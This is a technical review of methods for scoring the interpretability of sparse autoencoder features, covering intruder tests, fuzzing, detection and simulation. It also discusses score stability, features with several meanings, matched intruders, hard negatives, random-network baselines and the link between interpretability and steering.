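Detection has the lowest correlation with intruder accuracy on all three models. The embedding model's correlation with intruder accuracy is lowest on Pythia-160M (last column), so there is no sign that it benefited from training on data from the same layer as the features tested there.

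### Why does fuzzing do as well as the intruder test?

Fuzzing and intruder scores may correlate partly because most features that people can recognise are also easy to describe. If features that are recognisable but hard to describe, like the slightly official tone, were common, the correlation would be low. Paulo and Belrose's objection to requiring a description could still be right in principle, but the requirement seems to change the scores of relatively few features in these SAEs.

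Correcting for the noise in the human scores raises their correlation with fuzzing scores to about 0.85. That leaves roughly a quarter of the real variation in human accuracy unexplained, so the two measures may still disagree on some features. Reading the features with high intruder accuracy and low fuzzing scores would show whether they are hard to describe or whether the explainer wrote bad descriptions.

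Another reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test, like example embedding, show the judge where the feature is active. On SmolLM2, these scores correlate with each other at 0.75 or more, whether or not they involve a description, while detection correlates with them at only 0.48 to 0.64. Marking the active tokens thus appears to matter more than leaving out the description. The embedding model before tuning also fits this pattern, since it could make little use of the marks and its scores agreed most with detection.

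The marks can make such a difference because of cases like this one. Suppose a feature is active on the word "of" only after a quantity, as in "10 tons of wheat", and an explainer describes it simply as "the word 'of'".

- In fuzzing, the activating excerpts have marks on "of", while the random marks in the other excerpts usually fall on different words. The scorer can tell them apart easily, and the feature scores well.
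- In an intruder trial, four excerpts have a marked "of" and the fifth usually has some other marked word, so people find the intruder and the feature again scores well.
- In detection, the scorer sees no marks. Many non-activating excerpts also contain an "of", so the scorer accepts them wrongly and the feature scores badly.

Of the three measures, only detection reflects the missing condition about quantities, so its low correlation with human intruder accuracy is not simply a defect. Detection tests whether someone can predict from the text alone that a feature will be active, which is harder than recognising what the active tokens have in common. Human intruder accuracy is a standard only for that kind of recognition, though it may be the best one available.

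Fuzzing and intruder scores could also correlate because random marks can reveal which excerpts are non-activating in both tests. Repeating the comparison with copied marks would show how much of the correlation remains.

### How much variance does the description cause?

Intruder tests leave out the description, which should make their scores less dependent on arbitrary choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does not include an intruder test, but it provides a way to estimate the size of this effect. It measures how much four description-based scores change when researchers change one part of the pipeline. Three of the scores are simulation, detection and fuzzing. For the fourth, purity, a language model rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the description, and the score measures whether the feature is most active on the excerpts that express it.

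The experiments covered about 250 features at a time from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The researchers varied the following:

- the corpus, using the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten excerpts they sampled from a feature's 100 most activating ones, with five draws in all
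- the explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each description
- the architecture, using three kinds of SAE

They kept the scorer the same throughout. To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score when the pipeline changes, and the paper counts anything below 0.5 as poor.

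Simulation and detection scores both depended far more on the choice of excerpts than on wording. On Pythia, simulation had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.86 when only the wording changed, but about zero when the draw of excerpts changed. Detection had an ICC of 0.82 when the wording changed and 0.75 when the explainer changed, but only 0.18 for the draw and 0.15 for the corpus.

The paper also divides the variance among the five factors it varied. The next table groups these factors by whether an intruder test would remove them. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

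| Score | Explainer and wording (removed) | Corpus and draw (kept) | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 9%, 10% | 88%, 86% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 19%, 22% | 80%, 63% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 40%, 63% | 59%, 37% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 14%, 14% | 87%, 85% | 0%, 1% |

These figures are approximate. The paper's main text gives the draw's share of simulation's variance on Pythia as 59%, but its table gives 50%. The percentages also add up to about 100 without any share for differences between features, so they show how much the pipeline matters relative to the architecture, but not relative to the features.

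Except for fuzzing, the description accounts for less than a quarter of the variance. Some of the variance from the corpus and the draw also arises because the explainer sees different excerpts and may write a different description. But for one feature in the study, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The excerpts used for scoring must have caused that difference, and an intruder test also depends on a sample of excerpts.

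An intruder test can reduce the effect of which excerpts happen to be drawn by using more of them. In 100 trials, the judge sees 400 activating examples, counting repeats, from all ten activation deciles. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew ten at a time from the strongest. Its corpora were also small. Each had 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, while delphi's documentation recommends 10 million. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in its sample of the Pile, only 143 had ten activating excerpts. The choice of excerpts would probably matter much less in a typical intruder test on common features.

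More trials do not reduce the effect of the corpus. A feature for units might look clear in recipes and confusing in physics papers, and both impressions could be correct. But the study found that simulation scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text. The ten highest-scoring features on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict. Anyone who uses intruder scores to choose individual features should therefore repeat the test on a second corpus. Intruder scores can still vary with the judge too, and this study did not measure that variation.

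The paper recommends checking stability by repeating the scoring with several draws and computing the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Researchers can check the stability of intruder scores without extra requests by dividing each feature's trials into two halves that share no excerpts and comparing the scores.

### Was fuzzing really that unreliable?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of variation. Fuzzing's ICC on Pythia was 0.24 even when only the wording changed, and its highest ICC anywhere was 0.35. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that fuzzing scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.77. A score's correlation with another measure cannot normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which is 0.59 for a reliability of 0.35.

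The two studies probably measured fuzzing with very different precision. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature. In the other study, average fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If the scorer was close to guessing on most features, the features hardly differed in score, and the ICC had to be low. The low ICC is a good reason to check any fuzzing setup, but it does not show that fuzzing is always unreliable.

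### Averages over a whole SAE

Researchers often want to compare how interpretable two SAEs are, which requires a reliable average score but not a reliable score for each feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests. One of these measures averages a description-based interpretability score over 1,000 randomly chosen features.

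Chanin ran this measure five times on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE with different random seeds. The average was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would rule out seed noise. The average can be this stable even if the scores for individual features are unstable. If each feature's score had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 1,000 features would reduce it to about 0.003. Chanin also changed only the seed, whereas much of the instability in the other study came from changing the corpus.

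An average intruder score should benefit in the same way, but only if the test covers enough features. If scores varied as much as people's scores did on the SmolLM2 features, two SAEs tested on 105 features each would have to differ by about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 features each, 2.3 points would be enough.

An average score can be repeatable and still separate SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four SAEs of deliberately different designs and compared the spread between them with how much each one fluctuated during training. The ratio was 1.8 for the interpretability score and about 14 for reconstruction error. Chanin considers picking the best SAE from a single checkpoint close to a coin flip when the ratio is as low as 1.8. Intruder tests don't use a feature description, which might improve the ratio, but nobody seems to have tested this.

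Chanin also scored two damaged SAEs. Shuffling the decoder, so that each feature contributed the wrong pattern to the reconstruction, left the interpretability score unchanged at 0.790. An intruder test would not detect this damage either, because it uses only where features are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with random weights and a matching number of active features scored 0.694, not far below the trained SAE's 0.790. An average intruder score would be easier to interpret alongside a similar random baseline.

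### Costs and requirements

Chanin spent about $30 on interpretability scores for four SAEs, with five runs of 1,000 features each. That is at most 0.15 cents per feature, compared with 20 cents in the protein intruder test. Much of this gap probably comes from the price of the judge and the length of its answers. But description-based tests are also more efficient, because one request can return a yes or no for each of many excerpts, while an intruder trial uses five excerpts to get one answer.

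The table compares the measures, with costs ranked only roughly:

| Measure | What the judge sees | Description needed? | What is scored | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, people | Five excerpts with marks | No | Share of intruders found | Highest, in human time |
| Intruder test, language model | Five excerpts with marks | No | Share of intruders found | High, because it takes a capable model and many requests |
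| Example embedding | Excerpts with marks, converted to lists of numbers | No, though descriptions helped select the training data | AUROC for separating activating from non-activating excerpts | Lowest once the model is tuned |
| Fuzzing | A description and excerpts with marks | Yes | Whether the scorer accepts the right marked tokens | Moderate |
| Detection | A description and excerpts without marks | Yes | Whether the scorer picks the activating excerpts | Moderate |
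| Simulation | A description and text without marks | Yes | Correlation between predicted and recorded activations | High |
| Purity | A description and excerpts without marks | Yes | Whether the strongest activations fall on excerpts that fit the description | Moderate |

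## Can a feature pass without a single, precise meaning?

A feature with two unrelated meanings should score about 75% if the judge recognises both, which is higher than people's average score on SmolLM2 features. A feature can also pass when its real meaning is much narrower than the pattern the judge noticed. In the protein study, a rule based only on which amino acids were marked found slightly more intruders than the language model judge did.

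### Features with several meanings

Suppose a feature is active on units of measurement and on the names of chess openings, and each kind makes up half of its activating examples. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Jedryszek and Crook calculate the score of such a feature, but the calculation is short. It assumes that both meanings are equally common in every decile, that the judge recognises each of them easily, and that the intruder resembles neither. The judge is also assumed to look for an excerpt that shares a meaning with none of the other four, and to guess if there is more than one.

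The four activating examples can split in three ways:

- All four have the same meaning (probability 1/8). Only the intruder lacks a partner, so the judge is always right.
- Three have one meaning and the fourth has the other (probability 1/2). The fourth example and the intruder both lack a partner, so the judge is right half the time.
- Two have each meaning (probability 3/8). Every activating example has a partner, so the judge is always right.

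The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3}{8}\cdot 1 = 75\%.$$

If the two meanings have shares $p$ and $q = 1-p$, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of $1-2pq(1-2pq)$. This is lowest when the shares are equal, so under these assumptions no feature with two meanings should average less than 75%. More meanings lower the score, but only gradually:

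| Meanings | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 100% |
| Two, in a ratio of 9 to 1 | 85% |
| Two, equally common | 75% |
| Three, equally common | 56% |
| Four, equally common | 46% |
| Five, equally common | 40% |

Features with two or three meanings would thus exceed the 50% threshold that Jedryszek and Crook use. With only ten trials, as in some of the human tests, a feature with two equally common meanings would score 80% or more about half the time. A score of 95% over 100 trials practically rules out two equally common meanings. But if the second meaning appears in one example in twenty, the expected accuracy is still 91%, so a rare second meaning is hard to exclude.

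Showing the judge more activating examples would make this worse. With eight of them and one intruder, an activating example is rarely the only one with its meaning, so the expected accuracy for a feature with two equally common meanings rises to 97%.

Real judges may score lower than these figures. A judge that is told four excerpts share one pattern, and takes this literally, will find no such pattern when the examples split two and two. If it then guesses among all five excerpts, its overall accuracy falls to 45%. The score could also be higher, up to 100% if each decile contains only one of the two meanings.

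A score of 75% therefore doesn't distinguish a feature with two clear meanings from one with a single meaning that the judge sometimes misses. One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the judge twenty activating examples at once and ask whether they fall into separate groups.

### What a rule without context can do

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* compares its judge with rules that know almost nothing about proteins. Jedryszek and Crook answered the same 5,640 trials with three rules that used only the identity of the marked amino acids and ignored the surrounding sequence, the protein's name and the database annotations:

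| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | 34.3% |
| Rule comparing the mix of marked amino acids | 36.3% |
| Rule comparing the mix of nine physical and chemical classes | 35.1% |
| Rule checking whether the most common marked amino acid is missing | 32.6% |

The best rule beat the judge by about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.5. Of the 17 features that passed the 50% threshold with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The rule's lead was larger in trials where the number of marks did not single out the intruder, at 37.1% to 31.7%.

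This overlap doesn't prove that the judge relied on amino-acid identity, because two methods can pass the same features for different reasons. Better evidence comes from 150 trials in which the intruder and the genuine windows happened to share the same most common marked amino acid. The judge was right in 15.3% of these trials, compared with 34.6% of the other trials on the same features. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 22%, so the judge did no better than guessing. The identity rules were right in 1 to 2% of these trials, because a shared amino acid directs them away from the intruder. The judge was therefore not simply applying the same rule, but it apparently found no other cue that helped it identify the intruder.

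Still, these 150 trials are not a fair test of whether the judge can ever use context. If a feature responds to leucine almost anywhere, even a judge that understands proteins well would see nothing wrong with an intruder whose marks are on leucine. The trials arose by accident and probably include both such cases and others in which the context would have revealed the intruder.

The features that Jedryszek and Crook chose to represent structural and functional concepts don't settle the question either. They scored 48% on average, but the judge may have recognised amino acids rather than the concepts. The three features that reached 50% fire on a single amino acid 59 to 67% of the time, compared with 15 to 25% for the other three.

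Jedryszek and Crook call this share a feature's residue precision. On the main panel, 14 of the 25 features with a residue precision of at least one half passed the intruder test, compared with one of the 111 below that level. (The other five features fire too rarely to measure, and two of them passed.) Counting amino acids, which requires no language model, would have predicted most of the judge's results.

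### Silence on similar cases

An intruder trial tests whether a feature's activating examples share a property. It doesn't test whether the feature fails to activate on other text with that property, because the intruder usually lacks it.

One feature might be active on every histidine, an amino acid, and another only on histidines that hold a zinc ion in place. In a trial on either feature, the four genuine windows have marks on histidine, and the intruder's marks usually fall on something else. A judge who notices only "histidine" can therefore usually find the intruder in both cases. The two features can get the same score, even though only the second is specific to zinc binding.

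Both broad and narrow features passed the protein test. One fires on 98% of tryptophans in the data. Another fires on only 0.3% of histidines, but it picks out a particular one that helps protein kinases work. That histidine is in a short sequence called the HRD motif, and the feature finds nine of the motif's 23 occurrences. In proteins that contain the motif, it fires on no other histidine.

Jedryszek and Crook needed a separate check to tell such features apart. They had a language model describe each of the 17 features that passed, then compared the descriptions with protein databases. All the descriptions named the right amino acids, but the databases supported only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. For example, the model described feature 1242 as leucine and isoleucine at the end of a helix, but the feature was no more common there than leucine and isoleucine generally are.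 The intruder test never checked the part about helices, so the feature could score highly even though its description was wrong.

In this check, the HRD feature is enriched 4,516-fold at its motif compared with all amino acids, but 114-fold compared with other histidines. Much of the larger figure reflects only that the feature fires on histidine, which the judge could already see.

Language features can be just as easy to misread. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe features and give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's description of the feature on Neuronpedia was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence written to fit that description, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, did not activate the feature. Their own model described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence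 with three such titles activated it strongly. If four excerpts in an intruder trial had marks on "Hates" and the intruder had a mark on a noun, a judge who wrongly thought the feature responded to third-person verbs in general would still pick the intruder.

In these examples, a person could find the reason the feature is inactive, but sometimes no reason is visible. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature activates on texts that resemble its activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar texts without first describing the feature, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

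They did this for about 2,000 features of a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a description-based measure of interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures do not appear to be due to flaws in the new texts. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating examples.

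Tian and colleagues did not use an intruder test, but such features should do well in one, since their activating examples are coherent. One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the SAE has a more specific feature for algebra and can activate fewer features by using only that one. Someone who had seen only the activating examples would expect the mathematics feature to activate on algebra too.

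The 6% may not apply to other features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples and those that often stopped activating when the surrounding text was shortened. These criteria ruled out about four in five of the sampled features in this SAE.

### Is a shallow meaning a defect?

Jedryszek and Crook reasonably regard amino-acid identity as a legitimate property for a feature to represent. "Tryptophan" is a precise meaning for a feature that is active on nearly every tryptophan and on nothing else. Likewise, some language-model features may represent a particular word, and a judge who identifies them by that word has understood them correctly. The problem arises only when researchers take a high score as evidence that a feature represents something more specific, such as a zinc-binding site or a legal concept.

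A prompt that did not tell the judge to start with the amino acid might lead it to consider context more often. But in ordinary trials, even a judge that could recognise zinc-binding sites would rarely need to, because the amino acid is enough to identify the intruder. Changing the prompt also would not make the test better at checking where the feature is inactive.

It is less clear how far the result applies to language. Jedryszek and Crook tested one layer of one protein model, with one main judge, on features from a chosen range of activation frequencies. Language models were trained on far more English than annotated protein sequences, and may be better at identifying a word's meaning than an amino acid's surroundings. Text features can also be active on many different words. A rule that compares only the marked words would not group "kg" with "hours", so a judge would have to know what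 they mean.

However, there are only 20 amino acids, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In less than 3% of the protein trials, the intruder's marked amino acid was the one most often marked in the genuine windows. In text, a random mark would seldom fall on the same word as in the activating examples, unless that word was very common. If a feature is active on a single word, that word alone would therefore identify the intruder in nearly every trial.

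Paulo and Belrose do not report how well a simple rule would do on their trials. Researchers could find out by giving a judge only the marked words from each excerpt. If its scores stayed nearly the same, the original scores would be little evidence of whether features depend on context.

### Matched intruders

Jedryszek and Crook suggest that tests of context should use intruders with the same amino acid as the genuine windows. The same idea works for text. Suppose a feature is active on "charged" when it means accused of a crime, but not when it refers to prices, batteries or charging bulls. An ordinary intruder might be "The ferry left **before** noon", which anyone comparing the marked words would find. A matched intruder has the same marked word:

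1. Prosecutors **charged** the driver with fraud on Tuesday.
2. Police caught and **charged** two men after the robbery.
3. The hotel **charged** us for an extra night.
4. A federal prosecutor **charged** the former mayor with perjury.
5. Officers **charged** her with theft in March.

A judge who looks only at the marked word now has to guess, while one who notices the legal sense picks the third excerpt. But the third excerpt is the only one that isn't about crime, so a judge could also pick it by its topic alone. A stricter test would use the intruder "The court heard that the hotel **charged** guests twice", which matches the others in both word and topic. Each match rules out one easy way to spot the intruder, and researchers have to decide which of these matter for the feature.

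Comparing accuracy on ordinary and matched intruders can distinguish three features that would look alike in the standard test:

| The feature is active on | Ordinary intruder | Matched intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every "charged" | The judge finds it | Hardly any exist |
| "Charged" in the legal sense | The judge finds it | The judge finds it by noticing the sense |
| An arbitrary half of all uses of "charged" | The judge finds it | The judge can only guess |

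The search for matched intruders is informative in itself, as the first row shows. If a feature is active on 98% of a word's occurrences, that word is probably the feature's meaning, and there is little point in testing for a narrower one. Researchers should therefore report this percentage along with the scores.

A low score with matched intruders does not prove that the feature is arbitrary, as in the third row. The condition that activates it may lie outside the 32 tokens that the judge sees, or the judge may fail to notice it. Some matched intruders also come close to activating the feature. In an SAE that keeps the 32 largest values on each token, a feature can be inactive because 32 others had slightly larger values. Choosing intruders in which the feature's value was well below that cut-off would avoid this.

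These trials also take more work to build. A program can search for excerpts that contain the most common marked word but do not activate the feature. That is enough for "charged", but a feature for units of measurement needs intruders with words such as "kg" or "days", chosen to match the examples in the trial. Matching a whole topic or style is harder still. Scores will usually be lower than in the standard test, so the two kinds of trial need separate averages.

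### Harder negatives in other tests

Some description-based tests already include non-activating text that resembles the activating examples, often called hard negatives. These tests can need hard negatives as much as the intruder test does. Random negatives are likely to include similar text only if such text is common, so a detection test that relies on them may not check that the feature does not activate on it. For example, most random excerpts do not contain the word "charged", so the inaccurate description "the word 'charged'" would still score well for the legal feature.

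The protein study shows that the choice of sample can hide how poorly a description predicts a feature's activations. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well a simulator would predict each feature's activations if it knew only the feature's preferred amino acid. For the ten passing features that are active only in particular contexts, the median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein. It rose to 0.47 when half of the stretches were the feature's strongest examples. The prediction was equally crude in both cases, but the second sample contained fewer places where the amino acid was present and the feature was inactive.

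*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how hard negatives affect detection scores. The paper is mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort measures of SAE quality, but it also tests descriptions of features from eight language models. The tests use random non-activating excerpts as well as hard negatives, which are excerpts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder pattern is active. Two language models wrote the descriptions, and each tested the other's.

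For randomly chosen features of ordinary SAEs, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random negatives and between 0.64 and 0.71 with hard ones. Hard negatives lowered the average over the eight models from 0.79 to 0.68 with one pair of explainer and scorer, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when the two swapped roles. Since guessing gives 0.5, hard negatives removed roughly a third of the scorer's advantage over guessing. The descriptions therefore captured the general area of a feature better than its boundaries.

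An intruder test could use this method by taking each intruder from text that activates the feature with the most similar decoder pattern. This would be easy to automate because nobody would have to name the property to match. But two features can contribute similar patterns without being active on the same words, so the intruder might still stand out because of its marked word. Using both kinds of match would control for more of the easy explanations.

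With a good description, people can often tell which of two similar texts activates a feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He and colleagues showed three annotators a description and two similar texts, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all. Each annotator chose between the texts for 50 features, so guessing would give about 25 correct answers. They averaged 31 correct answers with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, about 41 with Claude's and nearly 44 with those from He and colleagues' own model.

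The last figure is 87%, which suggests that most of these features differ from similar text in ways people can recognise. But the annotators had a written description to point out the difference, and the large gap between the best and worst results shows how much it mattered. In an intruder trial, the judge would have to work out the difference from four examples. Running matched intruders on the same features, without descriptions, would show how often people can do that.

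## What do high and low scores leave unproved?

A feature can score high because it has one precise meaning, even if the language model didn't learn that meaning in training and doesn't use it to produce its output. Even sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights contain features that do well on common automated measures of interpretability. A low score doesn't prove that a feature lacks a clear meaning, because the pattern may lie outside the excerpt or the judge may not know enough to recognize it.

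### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models. If the scores reflected what a model has learned, they should drop sharply when its weights are random. The altered versions were:

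- **Re-randomised.** Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the mean and variance of the original weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised except for the embeddings.** The model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- **Step 0.** The model has the weights it started with, before any training.
- **Control.** The model keeps its trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector at the input, so the same word looks different each time.

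Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

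The control suggests why random networks do so well. A word normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers can change that vector without making different words look alike. If the input is a sparse sum of patterns, $x = Dz$, then a layer that multiplies it by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The patterns have changed, but the sparse coefficients $z$ are the same, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers are more complex, but in small experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity seemed to preserve such structure and perhaps strengthen it. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect explains their results.

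Many features of the random networks respond to a single token. One feature from the step-0 model is most active on "trainers", whether the text is about a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a re-randomised model, is most active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

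$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. This entropy is zero for a feature that is active on only one token. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, whereas in its random versions, features spread over many tokens tended to score worse. The average fuzzing score concealed this difference.

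Heap and colleagues recommend treating the common measures as useful but insufficient, routinely comparing SAEs with randomised baselines, and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. One measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

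$$\mathrm{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

The figures below are for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token:

| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder pattern keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point | 0.79 |
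| Frozen decoder | The decoder patterns | 0.57 |
| Frozen encoder | The directions to which the features respond | 0.48 |

To score interpretability, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to sort 100 excerpts per feature, half of which activated the feature. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). These scores come from a single run, and if the noise was similar to what Chanin found when repeating such a measure, a difference of up to about 0.025 could be chance.

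However, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A pattern with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder also trains freely, and the interpretability score depends on it. The closeness of the scores is therefore not very surprising.

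The frozen encoder is a better baseline for an intruder test because its features respond to random directions. About 30% of them still scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some features of a trained SAE may likewise be easy to describe by chance, although a trained SAE clearly has more features that are easy to describe.

In tests with three random seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on isolating known concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues also report that the baselines match trained SAEs on both tasks, which is too strong a claim for the baselines as a whole.

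Still, Korznikov and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers who propose a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, score them the same way and examine the gap on each measure separately. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Would intruder scores do any better?

Both studies scored features through written descriptions, and neither ran an intruder test, so extending their results to intruder accuracy is an inference. The inference is stronger for the study of random networks, which used fuzzing, than for the one by Korznikov and colleagues, which used a form of detection. Paulo and Belrose found that fuzzing scores track human intruder accuracy closely and that detection scores track it less well. They tested features of trained models, however, so their findings may not hold for random networks.

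Features that respond to a single token should score well in an intruder test, because the marked word is enough to identify the intruder. The "trainers" feature might even score higher than it does in fuzzing, because an intruder judge would not have to rely on the explainer's description of it as a mixture of people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations. But the explainer may have been given weaker examples that were that mixed. An intruder test also samples weak examples, so accuracy might fall faster across the deciles in a random network than in a trained one.

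In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, seven of the 17 protein features that passed the intruder test respond, at least weakly, to a large share of the occurrences of one amino acid. Six of the seven would meet a criterion that earlier work on ESM-2, a protein language model, used for amino-acid features. Hundreds of features also meet that criterion in SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. This is indirect evidence that passing the intruder test only weakly supports the claim that an amino-acid feature depends on what the model learned. The other ten features that passed are context-dependent, and none of them would meet the criterion.

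Researchers could test this directly by running 50 trials on each of 100 features from a trained model and 100 from a re-randomised copy. At the protein study's price per trial, these 10,000 trials would cost about $50.

### Where a feature is active and what it does

Paulo and Belrose criticise scoring based on predicted activations as "entirely correlational", because it may miss a feature's effect on the model's output. Their intruder test has the same limitation. The judge sees where a feature is active, but the feature's effect depends on its decoder pattern and on what later layers do with it.

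For example, the units-of-measurement feature could be active on every unit in the corpus, yet removing it might not change the model's predictions. Later layers might not use it, or other features might supply the same information. It could also have an effect unrelated to its apparent meaning, such as making the model more likely to end the sentence. To find out, researchers have to intervene by setting the feature's activation to zero or increasing it, then recording how the predictions change. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that their study lacks such interventions. Boltz-1 may not use a feature to predict a protein's shape, even if the feature is often active at zinc-binding sites.

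Paulo and Belrose describe a much harder test of whether people or language models understand an SAE's features. The person or language model predicts the features' activations, and researchers substitute these predictions for the real activations while the original model runs. If the predictions are accurate, the original model's performance should fall only slightly. Their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results. Good intruder scores are compatible with this failure, because picking one excerpt out of five is far easier than predicting a feature's activation on every token.

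### Interpretability and steering

Researchers can steer what a model writes by amplifying a feature. Amplifying a feature for cake, for instance, should make the model write about cake. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering.

They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score again depended on descriptions. To steer with a feature, they added its decoder pattern $v$ to the model's activations:

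$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha m v,$$

where $m$ sets the scale, for example the feature's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. They tried six strengths on ten instructions, using half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to evaluate it. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

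The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 across the 90 SAEs, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Part of the correlation could come from the feature descriptions. The steering judge has to be given a target concept, and if that concept comes from the feature's description, a bad description could lower both scores.

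The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was slightly but not significantly negative for those with about 520 and 820. The SmolLM2 SAEs in the intruder study keep 32 features per token, so they are closest to the group with the strongest correlation. But each group contained only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by about 53% compared with the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. Keeping only effective features may have narrowed the range of steering scores, which alone would weaken the correlation. Even so, anyone who wants features for steering should test their effects directly.

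The study compares averages over whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an uninterpretable one from the same SAE. It also doesn't test whether intruder scores would predict steering better than the interpretability scores it used.

### What a low score can miss

A low score can result from a weak judge or its answer limit, but even a capable judge with a working setup can miss a real pattern, partly because the excerpts are short. Each is less than 2% of the length of the 2,049-token sequences on which Paulo and Belrose trained their SmolLM2 SAEs. Researchers could rerun the test on low-scoring features with longer excerpts to find those that depend on more distant text, such as a feature that is active on a person's name only from the second mention onwards.

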